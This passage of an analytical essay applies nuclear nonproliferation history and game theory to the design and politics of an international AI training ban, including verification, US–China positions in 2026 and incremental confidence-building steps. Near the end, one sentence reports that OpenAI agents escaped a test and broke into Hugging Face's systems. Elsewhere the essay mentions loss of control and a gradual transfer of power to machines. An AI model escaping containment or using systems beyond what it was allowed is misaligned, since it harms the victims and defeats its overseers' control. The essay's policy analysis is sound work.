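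By November, inspectors still had not been let in. The IAEA reported that month that it did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether the plant contained nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter.

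The most urgent problem is Iran's enriched uranium. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts the stock at 440.9 kg, enriched to as much as 60 percent. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to do so for 17 months.

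Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out.

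Iran may be hiding something, but it also has a legitimate reason to keep inspectors away, because an attacker could use their reports to choose targets. An attacker could use an AI inspectorate's register of data centres in the same way. This risk strengthens the case for a promise not to attack inspected sites, and for keeping paid informants separate from the inspectorate.

The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and there is no public evidence that it has built a bomb. But they also left its enriched uranium unaccounted for and gave its leaders a stronger reason to want a weapon. Before June 2025, inspectors could have reported within weeks if Iran had moved its stock. Tracking it now depends almost entirely on foreign spies. As with Osirak, the attacks delayed the programme but made it harder to monitor, and it may take years to learn whether the delay justified the loss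 of monitoring.

### Limits built into the treaty

The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if the member itself decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A member can therefore acquire civilian nuclear technology under the treaty, learn how to use it, and then leave. Of the treaty's 191 parties, only North Korea has done so, perhaps because leaving is such a clear warning to other states.

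India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they broke no promise to its members by building nuclear weapons. But states outside the treaty can still weaken its rules. The Khan network, which came out of Pakistan's programme, supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against nuclear sales to countries that do not accept full inspections. The exemption gave India one of the main benefits of treaty membership without the treaty's obligations.

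The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* recalls that Argentina called the NPT's unequal bargain "the disarmament of the disarmed". Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that none of the five recognised nuclear powers can credibly claim to be keeping its promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving them without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

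Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The conference that ended on May 22, 2026 was the third in a row to end without one. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupied.

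The main dispute at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was over a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on inspected Iranian facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and never put the document forward.

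The members could not even agree on how to improve the reviews. The United States proposed adopting that part of the draft separately, but Russia and China opposed this, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The next conference will be in 2031.

These failures do not change anyone's legal obligations, and inspections continue in most of the world. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) still calls the treaty's record on proliferation impressive. It argues that review conferences should not be the main place to settle active crises, because a body that needs consensus will almost always deadlock over them. It contrasts 2026 with 1985, when Washington and Moscow set aside their differences and helped the conference reach agreement, although their arsenals were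 near their Cold War peak.

Cooperation between the two superpowers may have been essential from the start. In Coe's account, each realised that if it let its allies have the bomb, the other would do the same. Neither would gain much advantage and both would lose influence over their allies, so they did better by holding back allies as well as enemies. CSIS notes that the treaty has outlasted the Cold War by decades, which means this cannot be the whole explanation.

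### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson for an AI ban is to threaten sanctions before anyone starts a banned project. Most countries have no project near the limits of a ban and would need foreign chips to start one, so Miller's evidence gives good reason to think sanctions could deter them. It gives much less reason to think sanctions could deter a country with large AI companies and its own chip factories.

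The effect that Fuhrmann and Lupu measured may not transfer to an AI ban. Many countries joined the NPT without wanting a bomb, which has few uses and earns no money. A more capable AI model could bring in revenue from its first day, and almost every government and technology company would want one. Members of an AI ban would therefore be more reluctant from the start and have stronger reasons to cheat.

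Civilian industry could help deter violations, as it did with nuclear power. A company that relies on imported chips and foreign customers has a lot to lose, and its data centres give inspectors a reason to visit. But the same chips can train both permitted and banned models, whereas a power reactor's fuel needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb.

Nuclear violations also unfolded slowly enough for governments to make mistakes and try again. Fourteen years passed between the first evidence against North Korea and its first nuclear test. Iran was still not known to have a bomb more than twenty years after its secret nuclear plant became public. Governments used those years to negotiate and impose sanctions. A banned AI training run might take only a few days or months, so an AI body would have to decide in advance how to respond when inspectors find one.

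South Africa's nuclear disarmament would be hard to repeat with AI. Inspectors could weigh the uranium that South Africa handed over and compare it with what its plant had produced, but a government that gave up a banned model could hand over its chips and still keep a copy of the weights. Bombing a data centre might not destroy the weights either. Iran's uranium may have survived the destruction of its enrichment plants, and a model's weights would be even easier to save, because somebody could carry out a copy on a drive beforehand.

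A treaty needs to protect the benefits it promises to states that comply as much as the penalties it threatens for those that don't. If a state gives up a project in return for chips or an end to sanctions, the treaty should specify when those benefits begin and stop any government from cancelling them alone. It should also set the order of the steps, since the June 2026 dispute over inspections in Iran was about whether they would come before or after a final deal.

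An AI treaty would also need better rules for changing and leaving it. Compute limits have to be revised often, so letting any one member block a review would be a much more serious defect than it is in the NPT. A state that leaves could be required to give back the chips it received as a member, though this would be enforceable only if the chips were in joint custody or needed regular licences from abroad.

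The nuclear record provides the least evidence about how to restrain the most powerful states, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept their own weapons while they stopped others from getting them.

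## Whether the strongest states would accept the ban

An international body could deter the United States and China from developing dangerous AI only if both allowed it to. The 2025 draft ban by Scher and colleagues relies on both countries to lead it, so each would have to decide that it would be better off accepting a ban with inspections than racing the other.

### Why rivals rarely agree to limit arms

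Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be able to find a deal that leaves both better off, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that deals fail because the inspections that could remove the fear of secret cheating would also reveal too much. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

Inspections must therefore be thorough enough that a state expects to be caught if it cheats, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain more from exploiting what it learns than from keeping the agreement.

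A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows how these requirements can conflict. Let a be the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given month, and m the chance that the other side notices it in a month when it hasn't succeeded. Let c be the monthly cost of the project and G what success is worth, compared with getting caught. Finally, let R be the value that the deal creates, which is the most that one side can offer the other for complying. Cheating doesn't pay if

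[a + m(1 − a)]R ≥ aG − c.

The left side is what a state that cheats can expect to lose each month, because the deal ends if the project succeeds or is discovered. Suppose R is 100, G is 500 and c is 5. If the project has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each month, m has to be at least 39 percent. If that chance is 20 percent, m has to be at least 94 percent.

Suppose that inspections good enough to raise m above 60 percent would expose secrets the inspected state must keep. The two sides can then make a deal about the slower technology but not the faster one. These numbers are invented, but AI is a fast technology, so the problem is likely to be serious.

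Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three periods of history. In one of them, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, and inspectors with full access could have confirmed this. But the inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that protected him, while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the visits, American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

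Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a spy could easily see a huge ship that took years to build. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, a shortage the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

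In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. In 1987, the two sides agreed on narrower checks, including access to a single missile factory and a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

These cases don't rule out other explanations. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and nobody can know whether the United States would have left a fully inspected Iraq alone. But the 1987 treaty is encouraging for an AI ban, because it shows better-designed inspections can make a deal possible within a few years.

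### What a rival would learn from AI inspections

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this theory to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would be forbidden to start a training run above a certain amount of compute without declaring it first. Declared runs could be any size, so the agreement would provide warning without limiting AI.

National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large data centres to keep records that are hard to falsify. A technical office run by both countries would compare short reports from these records with lists of chips. If the reports and lists didn't match, the office could ask for limited access to the site.

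To check that a run stayed below the threshold, the office might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. This information would reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even brief reports would reveal more over time, since a series of monthly totals could show how often a laboratory runs large experiments. A rival could combine the totals with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until it had better AI to analyse them.

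Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A government that fears spying will share less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the rival country can use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

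Daley's remedy is to design each check to show whether a country is complying while revealing as little else as possible. For example, a sealed meter could send a weekly report stating only whether a site had exceeded the threshold. The inspected country could also confirm what the meter had collected and sent. Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a determined government, but the missile sensor worked on the same principle.

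A wide margin between the legal limit and the level that is dangerous also helps. Coe and Vaynman note that limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few extra weapons would then matter less. Similarly, if training runs are illegal above 10^24 FLOP but dangerous only above 10^26, inspectors can miss a small violation without missing a dangerous run, so they could use less precise instruments that reveal fewer secrets.

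Military data centres will probably cause the most resistance. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of civilian plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI treaty could let each country keep a small number of chips at closed sites, with inspectors at the gate counting what goes in. These chips and any hidden ones would together have to stay below the limit calculated earlier, which is about 7,900 H100s if real danger begins at 10^26 FLOP.

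An international inspectorate could in principle keep a country's secrets from its rivals by seeing everything and telling them only whether the country had complied. But the rivals might fear that the inspectorate would cover up a violation, and the inspected country might fear that a rival's spies had joined the inspectors, as American spies reportedly did in Iraq.

The two versions of the draft ban differ on who can see the agency's information. Under Article IV of the earlier version, in *If Anyone Builds It*, the agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. The later version lets the United States and China see everything, which would give up one of the main advantages of a neutral inspectorate.

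### When holding back is in a state's interest

Safe inspections are useful only if both governments want restraint. The main difference between the ambitious and frightened governments described earlier is that ambitious ones expect the winner of a race to gain lasting dominance, while frightened ones expect the winner to lose control of its system.

To see how one kind of government turns into the other, let d be the chance that a system built in a race is unsafe. If it is safe, the racers' payoffs from earlier apply: 3 each if both states hold back, 4 for a lone racer and 0 for its rival, and 2 each if both race. If it is unsafe, both states get −10, whoever built it. A state that races alone then gets, on average,

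4(1 − d) − 10d = 4 − 14d.

This falls below 3, the payoff from mutual restraint, when d exceeds about 7 percent. Above that level, neither state gains by breaking a ban the other is keeping. If an unsafe system counts as −100 instead of −10, the threshold drops to about 1 percent.

Fear of AI is still not enough to make a state hold back alone. If its rival races, a state that holds back gets −10d, where d is the chance of disaster, while one that joins in gets 2 − 12d, which is always higher. The rival's system may cause a disaster either way, and joining at least gives the state a chance of winning. Holding back is better only if a second racer makes disaster much more likely, for example by raising the danger from 10 percent to more than 25 percent.

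Let x be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is the better choice if

x > (2 − 2d)/(1 + 12d).

| Chance that a system built in a race is unsafe | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 5% | Racing is always better |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 14% |

A government is more likely to accept a ban if inspections make it more confident that its rival will comply, or if evidence of danger reduces the confidence it needs. But if one government puts the danger at 5 percent and the other at 30 percent, no amount of inspection will persuade the first to hold back. It would need evidence that AI is more dangerous than it thinks, or a large enough penalty for racing.

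### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that both governments should consider the danger high and the prize low. They warn that a race could lead to loss of control of a misaligned system, misuse by whoever controls the system, a war to stop the likely winner, or a gradual transfer of power to machines. Making AI follow human intentions would not by itself prevent the last three.

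Racing also makes safety research less useful. Many tests are meant to show when a developer should stop, which is little help to a developer that cannot stop without falling behind. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to learn how to make them safe. That is a fair point about some research, but solving the political problems requires more time rather than better models.

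Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state might need a very large lead in AI to dominate its rivals, who could reduce that lead by stealing its model weights or sabotaging its data centres.

Cooperation could also bring benefits beyond avoiding a race, since countries could share safety research and protection against misuse. In the final version of the payoff table, two states that hold back get 5 each, a state that races alone gets 3, and two racers get 1 each. Each state prefers to cooperate, but only if it expects the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase hares if they doubt one another.

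The argument has an important gap, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, since a state's own behaviour influences its rival's, and in 2025 they did not think a race had begun. A year later, AI companies said they were trapped in one. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio rejected that excuse before the UN Security Council, saying, "The race is not a law of nature" (Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Bengio may be right that the companies could slow down, but each still has to believe that the others would do the same.

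### What the leader would give up

A government that is ahead in AI can accept much of this argument and still refuse a ban, because it would be trading an existing lead for a promise. If the agreement collapsed after three years, its rival might have erased that lead by using the time to build chip factories and train engineers. Daley concedes that if a large lead brings a lasting advantage, the leader has no reason to join even an agreement that only provides warning.

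The leader is harder to persuade than the follower. Suppose a safe system would be worth 3.5 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower if both states race, instead of 2 each. If the danger is 10 percent, the leader needs to be 89 percent confident that its rival will hold back, while the follower needs to be only 53 percent confident. Inspections that satisfied China might therefore not satisfy the United States.

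A treaty could let the leader keep part of its advantage. The 1922 Washington treaty allowed the United States and Britain five tons of battleships each for every three of Japan's. An AI treaty could fix each country's share of the world's advanced chips. China might reject permanent second place, and Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s. But a fixed ratio would address the leader's fear that its rival would catch up during a ban.

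The leader could also keep its spare chips in monitored storage and restart its projects if the rival cheated. That would make the promise less risky to accept, but it would also shorten the leader's own breakout time, which the rival would notice.

These terms help only if the leader believes AI is dangerous. If a government thinks the danger is close to zero, its objection is reasonable given that belief, because it would be giving up something valuable to prevent a disaster it doesn't expect.

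### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

The American government took roughly this position in September 2026. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and promised not to stifle it.

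The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). He also saw no grounds for a pause (Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

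Fu Cong, speaking for China, wanted tighter regulation, plans for responding to emergencies and more cooperation between countries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. At the same meeting, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. He was asking for more international oversight than the American government would accept.

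Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the US administration and its allies are nearly alone in wanting AI to accelerate without government rules. But the United States has a veto and most of the leading AI companies, so being outnumbered does not matter much to it.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington on September 24. The White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council confirming both in almost the same words. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps important.

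The table includes four other initiatives. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, American AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

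| Initiative in 2026 | Verification | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | None; it asks governments to help develop tools | None |
| Security Council meeting, September | None; some speakers asked for it | None |
| Trump–Xi talks, September | None announced | None announced |
| White House accord with AI companies, September | Outside audits | None, since it is voluntary |
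| Paris Call, November | Outside testing "where appropriate", without common risk limits | None |
| Guterres's proposed framework, November | Independent oversight, still to be designed | Still to be negotiated |

None of these initiatives gives foreign inspectors the right to enter a data centre or imposes penalties on governments. They are useful mainly as evidence of what each side might accept next.

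China can support international rules more easily than the United States could, because limits on the most advanced AI would restrain the leader most. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework, where it has a veto in the Security Council. Fu's proposals, as reported, did not include inspections of Chinese data centres. Coe and Vaynman expect a closed society to lose more from inspections, because it keeps much more secret. During the Cold War, the United States generally pushed for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them.

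The two governments might therefore object to different parts of a ban, the United States to the limit and China to the inspectors. The American position leaves some room for negotiation, since the administration accepted a direct channel with China the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance. A ban may have to start as an agreement between the two countries, with an international body added later to carry out inspections.

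### Steps that need less trust

A leading state that is afraid to trade its advantage for a promise can make the trade in small steps, so that if it is cheated, it loses little and can stop. Uppsala University research on arms control treaties similarly suggests that reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events would be more feasible for AI than deep access to systems and training data.

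Incident reports are the easiest place to start, because the United States and China have already agreed on a channel for them. A report would cover what an AI system did, how its developer noticed and whether the problem had been fixed, without revealing the model's design. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over five days.

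These reports would show how honest a government was, at least when an incident had a foreign victim who could check the report against their own records. They would not show whether anyone was keeping to a compute limit. They could also change governments' estimates of the danger. In the example above, a government that put the danger at 5 percent would always prefer to race. If it raised its estimate to 20 percent, it would need only 47 percent confidence in its rival to prefer the ban.

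Declarations of training runs would come next. At first, each government could declare only the expected size, starting date and location of its largest runs. The other could compare this with what its satellites and spies already see, so no inspector would need to enter a building. A match would not prove that there were no secret runs, but a large data centre running at full power with nothing declared would need explaining. Over time, both sides would also learn how often honest declarations are wrong, which they need to know before they penalise wrong ones.

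A declaration still gives a rival useful information. To limit this, governments could start with a threshold high enough to cover only a few training runs a year, and give the details to a technical office instead of to each other. Daley suggests that the consequences of a violation could also increase in steps, from closer inspection to losing access to the other country's market.

Trial inspections would test the methods before either country relied on them. They could take place at a commercial data centre that handles no military work, or at one built for the purpose. One team would try to hide a training run while another tried to find it, and both countries would see how often the inspectors succeeded. A third team could try to extract secrets from the inspectors' data. The results would give negotiators measurements of the chance of detection and how much each method reveals, both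 of which they now have to guess.

Some of this work has started. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification methods installed on servers with H100 chips. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Technical cooperation of this kind has preceded political agreement in the past. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the nuclear test ban.

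Negotiators on AI can't wait that long, because methods that work in a trial could be too weak a few years later as algorithms improve. Governments might also settle for incident reports and never go further. To prevent that, they could agree at the start on what would trigger the next step. For example, if trial inspectors found at least 90 percent of hidden runs of a certain size without exposing secrets that both countries had agreed to protect, the two would start negotiating a binding limit within six months.

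Small steps also work only while no single violation can be decisive. Once a hidden training run could produce a system that dominates its rivals or escapes control, a state that is cheated once may not get another chance. The binding limit and supporting inspections have to be in place before then.
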